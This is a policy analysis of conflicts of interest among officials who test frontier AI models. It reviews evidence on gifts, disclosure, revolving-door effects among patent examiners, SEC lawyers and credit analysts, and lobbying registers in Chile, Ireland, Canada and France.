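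Evidence from working professionals supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016), DeJong and colleagues linked American drug companies' payment records for 2013 to the prescriptions of about 280,000 doctors. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting one of four brand-name drugs prescribed that drug more than doctors who had accepted none. Their odds of prescribing it were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and roughly double for an antidepressant. Most of the meals cost less than $20.

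This was an observational study, so the meals may not have caused the difference. Sales staff may have bought meals for doctors who already liked the drug, and a promotional lunch comes with a sales talk that could change a doctor's mind by itself. Doctors also make the same choice many times a year, whereas a tester may judge a company's model only occasionally. The study does show that the pattern appears among trained people with professional duties, which a student experiment could not.

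The two studies disagree about whether larger gifts have more influence. DeJong and colleagues found more prescribing after costlier meals. In Malmendier and Schmidt's laboratory experiment, a gift three times as large had a smaller effect, about 16 points instead of 29, although the difference was only marginally significant. They suggest that people had come to expect the larger gift and so felt less grateful, or that its purpose was too obvious. A code that bans lavish trips but permits coffee and sandwiches may therefore still leave officials open to influence. Schmidt told the American Economic Association that some fields should abolish gifts altogether.

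### Does declaring the interest help?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found disclosure in virtually every conflict-of-interest policy they considered. Disclosure achieved little in Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment. The gift raised the giver's sales by 29 points without disclosure and by 22 points when the client saw both the gift and the decision maker's choice. Adding a power to punish the decision maker left the rise at 21 points. Neither figure differed reliably from 29. Disclosure may have reduced the gift's effect more when the giver's product was plainly inferior, from 27 points to 7, but the evidence for that drop is borderline.

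Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent them suggestions. The experimenters paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and told only some guessers how their adviser was paid. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about the incentive and about $24 when the guesser did.

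The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues offered two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice can inflate it in advance. She may also feel free to pursue her own interest because she has given fair warning. The same researchers tested both reasons in later experiments, published as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). They also found a partial remedy. People corrected for biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

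That remedy suits an AI institute. A minister who reads a test report is much like the person guessing at the jar, because she cannot examine the model herself. If the report discloses that the tester owns shares in the company, she learns that the findings may be too kind, but not by how much. She could find that out from a second report by a tester without shares. An ethics office that receives the declaration can move the tester to other work before the tester writes anything. The experiments provide little evidence about disclosure to such an office.

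Later research is more favourable to disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it. An official can do the same by selling her shares or declining a dinner, so a public register may deter conflicts even though it does nothing to reduce the bias they cause. It cannot deter a conflict she cannot avoid, such as having worked for the company last year.

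Reputation might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A government with a single testing institute cannot switch to a competitor, so this protection hardly applies to AISI or its American counterpart.

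Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn against relying on the experiments that favour disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when the set-up makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They were writing about medicine, where a doctor may sincerely believe that the treatment she profits from is the best one. A tester may likewise sincerely believe that a former colleague's model is safe, and readers of her report may see no reason to discount it.

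### Who gets the meeting

Money can also buy access to officials. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, working with a political organisation that was seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices. Everyone who would attend was a member of the organisation who had donated to political campaigns. The organisation randomly chose which offices to tell about the donations, so the two groups of requests differed only in whether the office knew.

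Offices that knew the visitors were donors made senior policymakers available three to four times as often. The gap was wider for the most senior people. In an early version of the results, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when they thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5% when they knew they were donors, according to a press report on Election Law Blog. These percentages represent only a handful of meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The visitors were not famous or especially rich, and Kalla and Broockman inferred that large donors would get access even more easily.

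The experiment does not show why the offices behaved this way. In an interview that ThinkProgress quoted, Kalla and Broockman said that officials might hope to raise money from donors, but might also expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote. The motive matters when applying the result to regulators, because a civil servant at a testing institute raises no campaign money and needs no votes. She might still assume that a developer's staff are better informed than an online safety campaigner, and give the staff the meeting for that reason.

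Members of Congress and ministers are much more like the people in the experiment. Even for them, the experiment measured meetings, not decisions. A politician can meet a company and still vote against it, but people who never got a meeting have less chance to explain why she should.

### Loyalty, outlook and information

An official who used to work for an AI developer may feel grateful to the people who trained her there, and perhaps proud of a model she helped build. A former employee with a grievance may instead judge the company too harshly.

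In *The Impact of Gifts and Shared Experiences on an Investor-Manager Relationship*, Hoyer and van Winden (2025) compared the influence of gifts with that of loyalty formed through shared experience. Students playing investors each picked an anonymous manager. In some sessions, the manager could send the investor a small sum. In others, the pair together watched an unrelated project succeed or fail. The manager then ran a new project, and the investor decided whether to keep or replace the manager. Neither the payment nor the earlier project gave any information about the new project's prospects.

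Investors' decisions depended strongly on whether the manager had sent money, even though he had run a project in between. The shared success or failure made no detectable difference compared with students who had no manager. This suggests that a favour creates a stronger bond than a common history. But watching a short animation with an anonymous stranger is very different from spending three years in the same research team, so the result is weak evidence of how a former OpenAI engineer would treat OpenAI.

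An official who never worked in industry can still absorb its view of the world. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) and described three ways it happens: regulators adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. The effect is likely to be strongest where the technical questions are hard and the evidence does not settle them, because the official then has to decide whom to trust.

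Frontier AI meets that description. Testers and developers often trained in the same university departments and go to the same conferences, and some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described officials deferring to engineers. Kwak's argument rests on social psychology and circumstantial evidence from finance, so it shows that cultural capture is plausible but doesn't measure it. Cultural capture is also hard to test for, because an official who agrees with the industry may have weighed the arguments and found them right.

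Comparing an official's decisions about rival companies would not reveal cultural capture, because she would be equally lenient to all of them. Regulators might counter it by recruiting some staff from other fields, such as aviation safety or medicine, or by meeting regularly with the industry's critics.

Relying on the industry for information can bias even an official who shares none of its views. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites legal scholar Gary Marchant's point that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. That is one reason they turn to industry experts for guidance. A tester who sees a model behave strangely may have to ask its developer whether she has found a dangerous ability or a fault in the test. The developer's engineers know the system best, but they also have the most to lose if she has found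 a dangerous ability.

Dickinson argues that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, so legislators should pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies and rely on general ones, such as those against fraud and negligence. That would give companies fewer new rules to influence, but it would not remove the need for their information, because a court hearing a negligence claim over an AI model would also have to find experts who understood it.

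Conflict-of-interest rules can make this last problem worse. If strict limits on shareholdings and later jobs discourage people who have built frontier models from joining an institute, its staff will have to take more of the developers' explanations on trust.

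## Do regulators who later join industry, or came from it, act differently?

Studies of financial regulators mostly find that officials who later join industry are no more lenient than colleagues who stay, and some find that they are tougher. However, patent examiners and credit analysts have favoured the firms that later hired them. These findings can both be true, because an official can be strict with most companies but lenient with a future employer.

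Comparing officials who leave with those who stay cannot settle the question, because those who leave may be more capable, may handle different cases or may always have held different views. Comparing one official's decisions across firms avoids that problem but requires records that include names, such as those the US Patent and Trademark Office releases.

### Favours for a future employer

A patent examiner decides whether an inventor gets a patent and how much it covers. Many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied these moves in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* and revised their results in 2024. By 2024, an examiner with two years' service earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000.

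The office allocates applications almost at random among the examiners in a specialist group, so an examiner can't pick out easy applications from a firm she likes. Its letters show her name and the law firm's, so each knows who the other is. A supervisor has to approve her decisions, but this is mostly a formality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms those examiners later joined. The patent office granted 63% of the applications. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lower estimate controls for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's usual success rate, so neither can explain it.

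There is a more innocent explanation. An examiner might admire a firm's applications, grant them on their merits and later apply to work there for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann made several checks that count against this:

- **Neighbouring firms.** Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. The increase was about 5 points, over half the size of the effect for the actual employer.
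- **The job market.** Leniency towards the future employer averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Admiration for a firm's work should not rise and fall with the economy.
- **Old universities.** Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the place where they had studied, which is also where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed in the office showed no such pattern.
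- **Quality.** Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often than others, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

The evidence on quality is the easiest to dispute. Citations reflect an invention's influence, so a law firm skilled at drafting applications for ordinary inventions might win more grants and collect fewer citations without any favouritism. But drafting skill doesn't explain the results for the job market or examiners' old universities. Together, these results make the patent study the strongest evidence that hopes of a job bias official decisions.

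The favours also affected how much a patent covered, which grant rates don't measure. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifying words, on average about 65 to the shortest independent claim. Examiners required 11.5 to 13.9 fewer added words when the applicant's law firm later hired them.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that none of this requires a secret bargain, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job. They also found that patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations overall than patents granted by their colleagues. The examiners who did favours for likely employers may therefore have been better than average at the rest of their work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that the patent office should restrict later jobs.

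Credit analysts show a similar pattern, although they work for private companies. Rating agencies judge how likely firms are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave to work at firms they have rated. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes a newspaper interview in which Barney Frank, a former congressman, said that criticising a firm while hoping for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature".

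*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) tested this by comparing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. If two agencies normally give a firm the same rating, but an analyst at one of them rates it half a notch higher shortly before joining the firm, the extra half-notch is the suspected favour. If the firm's finances had improved, the other agency should have raised its rating too.

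Credit rating analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they switched jobs, but Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that the same analysts inflated other firms' ratings. Market measures of the firms' credit quality showed that the inflated ratings had become less informative, which suggests that the analysts were not acting on good news that rival agencies had missed. The effect was small, roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. They doubt how far it applies to government employees, because market forces do not discipline government employees' work.

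Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, and found much less favouritism. On average, analysts who later left for firms they rated performed no differently when rating their future employers. But in their last year at Moody's, their performance on those employers' securities began to deteriorate, according to ProMarket, an economics publication. Rules on reporting job talks should catch such favours, because an analyst in her last year may already be negotiating. They would do less about the patent examiners, who were lenient towards whole neighbourhoods of firms where they might one day apply.

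### Tougher prosecutors and busier regulators

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities markets, bring cases against companies that have misstated their accounts. Many later join the law firms that defend such companies. A firm might hire an SEC lawyer because she was accommodating to the companies she investigated, or because she was good at winning cases against them.

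deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. To measure toughness, the researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

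Lawyers who left for law firms collected more in cases where the SEC won any money, but their cases were otherwise similar to those of other lawyers. The toughest enforcement came from lawyers whose experience was most useful to their next employer, which deHaan and colleagues measured by counting how often that employer had defended clients in the sample. Each additional case, roughly the step from a middling count to the top quarter, was associated with 28% more money collected, a 6.8% rise in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% rise in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

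Ability is the most likely alternative explanation, since good lawyers win more and also get better jobs. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving, and the pattern remained. They also noted that able lawyers who joined other kinds of firm had not been any tougher as regulators. But ability is hard to measure, and an Ivy League degree is a crude proxy for it. For the public, it may not matter whether the prospect of a job made these lawyers work harder or attracted lawyers who already worked hard.

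Some results pointed towards favours. Among lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters, who have the easiest access to its senior officials, the link between later joining a specialist employer and criminal proceedings was weaker than among lawyers at other offices. The other two measures showed no such difference. The SEC also collected less money when the defence firms employed many of its former lawyers. Any such influence would come from people who had already left, so better behaviour by current staff would not remove it.

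No lawyer in deHaan and colleagues' sample joined a firm that she had opposed in a case, and only four joined a firm that had defended a case alongside one they had opposed. The researchers could therefore test whether job prospects made lawyers more lenient in general, but not whether lawyers went easy on the firms that later hired them, which is the bias found among patent examiners.

deHaan and colleagues also studied only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff that took place long before an investigation reached litigation. The SEC does not say which companies it investigated and then left alone, so nobody outside can check for favours at that stage. The researchers tried an indirect check. They reasoned that the SEC has little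 choice but to pursue a front-page scandal, so a lawyer who wanted to do a favour would have to do it later, through milder charges. They found no sign of this.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared the number of people moving between regulators and private employers with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. When enforcement was harsher, more regulators left for private employers, and even more people joined the regulators. If leniency were the way to win a job at a bank, fewer regulators should have left for banks at those times.

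Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators learn complex rules on the job and then sell that knowledge. But harsh enforcement also makes banks anxious to hire anyone who can deal with the regulator, so a lenient examiner might benefit as much as a strict one, and state totals don't show which examiners got the jobs. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent" and say it cannot rule out distortions at a finer level.

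Their data also show that regulators lose expertise quickly. About 88% of the people who started work at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years. Of those who started two decades later, only 64% did, and the better educated left soonest. Losing its best staff is a problem for a regulator even if none of them ever does a favour for industry.

More recent work on senior officials also finds no general tendency to go easy on industry. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang compared American federal regulators who moved between government and the private sector with those who did not. Those who moved oversaw more rules, handled more complex ones, and issued more enforcement actions. Duchin and colleagues see this as a challenge to the theory of regulatory capture. The pattern may also mean that people with experience outside government get bigger jobs, since an official who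 oversees more rules probably has more breaches to punish.

Tough enforcement isn't necessarily in the public interest either. In *The revolving door*, the legal scholar Wentong Zheng reviews the mixed evidence and offers a "market expansion" theory. Complicated rules and frequent prosecutions create work for people who can explain the rules and defend the accused, so an official who plans to do that work later gains by increasing demand for it. Her enforcement record would look excellent in all the finance studies described above. An AI regulator with the same plan might favour an elaborate testing standard that only former testers knew how to meet.

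### What employers pay for

Companies that hire former officials may be paying for their expertise or for their contacts. In lobbying, contacts are clearly worth money. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in immediately fell by 24% and stayed lower. The fall was larger for more senior politicians. A senator's departure doesn't reduce a lobbyist's general knowledge of law and politics, so that kind of expertise can't explain the fall.

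Her knowledge of what that one senator wanted does lose its value on the same day, so the 24% drop reflects the loss of both access and inside knowledge. She still keeps about three-quarters of her revenue, which suggests that clients were paying for much more than her link to one politician. Congressional staff are a poor match for technical testers, but a former minister or adviser who lobbies for an AI developer is in much the same position as these lobbyists.

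Financial firms seem to get more than contacts from hiring former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that 31% of the 994 firms in their sample had at least one director or senior executive from a regulator. Shive and Forster reported that on the day a firm announced hiring a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry, or 0.8% if the person joined the board or became one of the top three executives.

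The rise in the share price can't show whether investors expected better management or gentler treatment from the regulator. But in the quarter after the hire, the firms' risk fell and their risk management increased, especially when the recruit came from an agency that supervises financial risk directly. A firm that hired a former regulator for protection so that it could take more risks would be expected to do the opposite. The most likely alternative explanation is that these firms had already decided to become more cautious, perhaps under pressure from the regulator, and hired someone who could help. In either case, the results concern what former officials did for their new employers, not whether they had been lenient in office.

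### Officials who came from industry

Far fewer studies look at people who move into government, although AI institutes depend on them. deHaan and colleagues found no difference in toughness between SEC lawyers who came from law firms and those who did not, even when the lawyer's old firm often defended clients against the SEC. But they had career histories for only 195 of their 666 lawyer-case pairings, and 141 of those 195 involved a lawyer from a law firm. With so few observations, they could easily have missed a modest bias.

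Lawyers represent whoever hires them, so a defence lawyer who moves to the SEC may have no attachment to the companies she once defended. An engineer who spent years building a developer's models and then tests its next one for a regulator is judging something much closer to her own work.

Nursing-home inspectors in Australia are a closer match, because some had managed the kind of home they later inspected. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) separated three attitudes that people often group together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Past employment in the industry did not predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a future job there did.

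These findings concern attitudes, and a sympathetic inspector may still write a strict report. Sympathy may also come first, since someone who already likes nursing homes is more likely to want to work in one. Even so, the results suggest that a code needs to treat past jobs and hoped-for jobs separately, because a rule that kept a recruit from inspecting her old employer would not address her hopes of joining another.

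A few leaders can have a large effect on enforcement because they choose which cases their staff pursue. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and focused on the agency's leaders instead. They argued that hiring division heads from outside may expose the agency to cultural bias, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). Most of the studies above would miss a bias that a division head had passed on to all her staff.

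### Why the results differ

The effect of job moves depends on the agency, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which contrasts the patent office with other parts of government. Agencies differ in whether one official can grant a favour alone, whether anyone else can see it, and whether she can tell who her next employer might be. The studies also differ in what they compare.

| Officials | Who makes the decision | Who can see it | Link to the future employer | Did they favour that employer? |
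|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | One examiner, with light supervision | The law firm sees her name; outsiders rarely look at a single application | Decided the firm's own applications | Yes, by 8.5 to 11.9 points |
| Credit analysts | An analyst within a rating agency | Investors and rival agencies see the rating | Rated the firm itself | Yes in Cornaggia and colleagues' study, by a small amount; only in the last year in Kempf's |
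| SEC trial lawyers | On average, between two and three lawyers per case | Charges are public; dropped investigations are not | Never opposed the firm in the cases studied | The data could not show it |
| Bank regulators | The CVs do not show | Severe enforcement orders are on record | The study did not match regulators' decisions to employers | The data could not show it |

The last two columns explain much of the apparent contradiction. Researchers found favours when they could match an official's decisions to the firm that later hired her. The studies that found toughness, or no difference, mostly averaged an official's work over many firms. If Tabakovic and Wollmann had looked only at the average quality of patents from examiners who later left, they would have found it above average and might have concluded that job prospects did no harm.

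An official who decides alone can probably do favours more easily than one on a team, whose colleagues would have to overlook the favour or join in. There is little direct evidence for this, though. When deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers on small and large teams, they found no consistent difference in general toughness. This result doesn't show whether colleagues would stop a favour to a particular firm.

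Visibility can encourage favours or deter them. An official who does a favour in the hope of a job needs the employer to notice it, but runs a risk if the public notices too. Patent examiners worked under almost ideal conditions for favours, because the law firm knew who had granted its application and hardly anyone else was watching. Credit analysts' ratings were public, but a slightly generous rating looks much like an honest difference of opinion, which may be why they inflated ratings only a little.

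Regulators may also be more tempted to do favours when they can tell who is likely to hire them. A patent examiner in a narrow technical field soon learns which law firms send her applications, and those firms are the most likely to want her. An SEC lawyer faces whichever firm the accused company hires, but she could work for dozens of others, so her best strategy may be to impress them all by building a reputation for winning. No study has varied these features one at a time, so they remain plausible explanations of a pattern across a handful of agencies.

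### How AI model testing compares

None of these studies covers people who test AI models, but on two of the three features, model testing looks more like patent examination than an SEC lawsuit.

AI testers can identify their likely future employers more easily than patent examiners could, because the field has so few companies, and a tester may well examine models from several of them during her time at the institute. Patent examiners had to guess which of many firms in a city might be hiring, yet they were still lenient enough for the effect to appear in the statistics. A tester with five possible employers has at least as much reason to be lenient. A frontier developer can probably also offer a much larger pay rise than the examiners received.

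Because institutes keep many results confidential, the developer can also see what a tester did more easily than the public can. As with patents, the people who might reward leniency are better informed than the people who might object to it. Publishing more results would help, but institutes have good reason to withhold findings that describe how to misuse a model.

Whether one tester can slant a result alone depends on how her institute divides the work. If three people attack a model separately and compare notes, a lenient tester will struggle to hide a weakness the others also found. But a specialist who runs all the biology tests because nobody else can has as much discretion as a patent examiner. The shortage of experts makes it tempting to rely on one specialist, especially when a developer allows only a few days for testing before release.

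A tester's most effective favour to a company might leave no trace. A patent examiner has to grant or refuse an application, but a tester can stop trying one kind of attack a day early and truthfully report that she found nothing. This resembles the SEC dropping an investigation before filing charges, which deHaan and colleagues could not observe. A review of her finished report would not show that she stopped early, but a log of which attacks she tried, and for how long, might reveal it.

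The institutes cannot block a release, so a lenient test report is probably worth less to a developer than a granted patent is to its owner, and gives the developer less reason to reward the favour. This difference would shrink if a government required developers to pass a test before release.

The numbers make it unlikely that anyone will soon repeat the patent study for AI. Suppose testers passed 63% of models in general and 71.5% of models from companies that later hired them, which is the smaller of the two patent effects. The number of decisions *n* that a researcher would need in each group is roughly

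***n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²**

where *p* and *q* are the two pass rates, and 7.84 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With *p* = 0.63 and *q* = 0.715, *n* comes to about 470. The American centre had completed a little over 40 evaluations of all kinds by May 2026, and only a few could have involved a tester who later joined the company concerned. A bias as large as the one at the patent office could persist there for years without showing up in the statistics.

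Cornaggia and colleagues' method needs less data to raise a suspicion, because it compares two judgements of the same thing. When the British and American institutes test the same model, an auditor could check whether one repeatedly missed weaknesses that the other found, and whether the testers responsible later joined the developer. The auditor would have to allow for differences in access and time, and a few cases would prove nothing about any individual. Both institutes would also need to record who ran each test and where their staff went next.

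## Do codes that bind the officials being lobbied limit undue influence?

Codes for lobbied officials can produce a large public record of who met whom, but there is very little evidence on whether they change officials' decisions. Most governments that regulate lobbying put the main duties on lobbyists. In 2014, Chile instead required officials to record their own meetings, trips and gifts, which is why much of what we know about such codes comes from Chile.

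### What the OECD asks for

The main international standard is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), which carries no penalty for governments that ignore it. Much of it covers what lobbyists should disclose, but several parts deal with officials.

Governments should give officials clear standards for dealing with lobbyists and tailor them to posts at particular risk. The standards should explain how to check who a lobbyist is, how to judge evidence that may be biased, and how to handle gifts and hospitality. Officials should also give different interests fair access and seek out people the process might otherwise overlook. An AI institute drafting a testing standard would therefore have to approach a developer's critics rather than rely on whoever writes in.

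The OECD sees risks in moves both into and out of government. It wants governments to deal with the conflicts of people who join a regulator from the industry it regulates. For people who leave, it suggests cooling-off periods and a ban on exploiting inside information. Outside experts need conflict-of-interest rules too, which would cover an unpaid adviser such as Matt Clifford.

The most ambitious proposal is a "footprint" for each public decision, a file that lists who tried to influence the decision, what they submitted and what officials did to hear from others. A meeting log shows whom one minister saw in one month, while a footprint would let a reader start from a changed clause in a draft rule and look for whoever asked for the change.

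But the OECD defines public decisions as policies, programmes, laws, contracts, licences and appointments. A safety test of a single model does not clearly fit this definition, so an institute could follow the advice and still keep no footprint for its test reports. Governments may also withhold confidential or market-sensitive information, which includes much of what a tester sees.

Few governments do most of this. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* scored about 60 countries against a checklist. On average, member countries met 43% of the criteria for lobbying rules in 2025, compared with 44% in 2022. They met 38% of the criteria for putting such rules into practice, up from 35%. Counts of individual rules are more informative than these scores, because the checklist also covers matters such as public registers of company owners, so a country could score badly while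 binding its officials tightly.

| Rule or practice | Countries, of about 60 |
|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods for public officials | 42 |
| Public lobbying register | 29 |
| Code on contacts between officials and lobbyists, with practical examples | 14 |
| At least one investigation under the lobbying rules in the last full year | 14 |
| Ministers' diaries published online | 12 |
| Cooling-off periods for lobbyists who enter government | 3 |

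Restrictions on the jobs officials can take after leaving office are three times as common among countries as detailed codes on officials' dealings with lobbyists. In a 2023 survey cited by the OECD, an average of 49% of people expected that a senior official would grant a political favour in return for the offer of a well-paid private job.

The number of investigations is hard to interpret. About half the countries with a register reported an investigation. In the others, everyone may have complied, but the OECD also suggests that some laws were too new to have led to one and some supervisors had no mandate to look for breaches.

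### Who has to record what

Chile's lobbying law, *Regula el lobby y las gestiones que representen intereses particulares* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2014), binds ministers, agency heads, ambassadors, members of Congress and many others. It also covers anyone on regular pay who makes important decisions or decisively influences someone who does. Each agency head publishes a list of these people every year. Anyone can ask the agency to add a name, and it must answer within ten working days and give reasons if it refuses.

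That procedure would suit an AI institute, where a junior engineer's opinion of a model may matter more than her job title suggests. The condition about pay would be less suitable because it leaves out unpaid advisers.

Chilean officials must record their meetings with people who want to influence a decision, the gifts they receive, and their official trips, including what each trip cost and who paid for it. Institutions publish the entries at least once a month, and the Transparency Council, a public watchdog, collects them on one website. An official who fails to record something on time faces a fine of 10 to 30 monthly tax units, and one who knowingly enters false information faces 20 to 50. The largest fine is under $5,000 at recent exchange rates. The institution also publishes the offender's name for a month.

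Ireland's Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015 requires lobbyists, rather than officials, to register and file a return every four months. According to the OECD's *The Regulation of Lobbying and Influence in Chile*, which compares Chile's system with others, Ireland's Standards in Public Office Commission reviews every registration and can investigate and prosecute offenders. The commission also oversees a separate ethics law for officials, so it supervises both lobbyists and the officials they lobby.

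Canada also makes lobbyists, rather than officials, file returns, and its Lobbyists' Code of Conduct governs how lobbyists behave. The Commissioner of Lobbying can ask current and former senior officials to confirm what a lobbyist has declared, and can summon witnesses and take evidence under oath. A separate rule bars the most senior office holders from lobbying for five years after they leave office.

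In France, lobbyists file annual reports with the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which also vets the private jobs that former ministers take within three years of leaving office. In 2024, France extended that period to five years where there is a risk of foreign influence. For some senior posts, including those in ministers' private offices, the HATVP checks candidates who have worked in the private sector in the previous three years. According to the OECD, ordinary civil servants who leave for a company need clearance only from their own department, unless their manager has doubts and refers the case. An engineer who tests AI models for the French government would probably need only her manager's approval to take such a job.

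Canada, France and Ireland allow prison sentences for some breaches of their lobbying laws. Chile's law provides for fines on people who give false information when they request a meeting, but it doesn't assign anyone to investigate them or collect the money.

### One meeting in two registers

Suppose a frontier developer wants a government to soften a draft rule on model testing. On 11 May its head of policy, a former senior official, asks to meet the deputy minister in charge of the rule. They meet on 20 May. A week later she sends the deputy minister a WhatsApp message proposing new wording.

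In Chile, she would request the meeting through an online form, stating whom she represents, who will attend and whether anyone is paying her. The deputy minister would have three working days to accept the request, refuse it or pass it to a colleague. Afterwards, the deputy minister's office would add the meeting to the register, which it must update on the first working day of June. A journalist could read about the meeting within a fortnight.

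In Ireland, the meeting would fall in the reporting period from May to August. The developer would have until 21 September to file its return, which would appear online as soon as it was submitted. If the government had settled the rule in July, the public would learn about the lobbying two months too late to object.

The Irish return would say more about the lobbying itself, though, judging by the OECD's list of its contents.

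| What a reader could learn | Chile | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the entry | The deputy minister's office | The developer |
| When it appeared | Early June | By 21 September |
| Date and place of the meeting | Yes | Not required |
| People involved | Everyone present | The official contacted and the person mainly responsible for the lobbying |
| Subject | Yes | Yes |
| The result the developer wanted | Not required | Yes |
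| That the head of policy was once a senior official | Not required | Yes, if her old post was one the law covers |
| The WhatsApp message | No | Yes, as part of the account of its lobbying |
| A trip the developer paid for | Yes, with the cost | Not in the return |

Neither register would show whether the deputy minister agreed to the rewording. Without a footprint, a reader would have to compare the entry with successive drafts of the rule.

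The OECD notes that Chile's registers omit meetings that officials request themselves, as well as emails, unplanned conversations and requests that officials turn down. The 2014 law also exempts information that an authority has expressly asked for. Under these rules, Andy Burnham's telephone calls to developers and the discussion that Peter Kyle requested with Demis Hassabis might have gone unrecorded.

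### Full registers, few penalties

Chilean officials recorded 673,403 meetings (over 6,000 a month), 690,439 trips and 54,821 gifts between November 2014 and October 2023, according to Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley que moderniza la regulación del lobby* (2024), a government bill to reform the country's lobbying law. A legal duty can therefore get officials to keep records on a large scale, even when the fines are small.

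Chile has no procedure for checking that entries in these records are accurate or that officials have entered every meeting. The Transparency Council told the OECD that some mayors recorded too many meetings because they believed every meeting with an outsider was lobbying. The records also include hundreds of thousands of routine trips, which makes it harder to spot any that a company paid for.

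Enforcement has been rare. The OECD reports that the authorities opened only 22 proceedings for breaches of the law from 2018 to 2022 and had completed ten of them by December 2023. No information was available on whether any of the ten had led to a penalty. If officials recorded meetings at a steady rate, there was about one proceeding for every 17,000 meetings. Because nobody was checking the entries, the low number could mean either that officials rarely broke the law or that breaches went undetected.

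Part of the problem is that Chile's Comptroller General, the state auditor, investigates and proposes a fine, but in most cases the offender's own agency head has to impose it. The Comptroller General has complained that some proposed penalties never take effect. The director of an AI institute would have a further reason to hesitate, because punishing a tester for not recording a dinner hosted by a developer would embarrass that developer, whose cooperation the institute needs.

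Chile's government acknowledged in a 2024 bill from the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia that the law sets no conduct duties for lobbyists, has no rules on officials' later jobs and is a weak deterrent. The bill would make clear that arranging a meeting for somebody else is lobbying.

The Transparency Council went further, asking for penalties that rise with the seriousness of the breach and for registers that cover more than accepted meetings, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia presenta propuestas para modernizar la regulación del lobby* (2024). CNC's *Movimientos proyectos semana del 27 al 31 de julio* (2026) records that the Chamber of Deputies had still not completed the first stage more than two years after the government introduced its bill.

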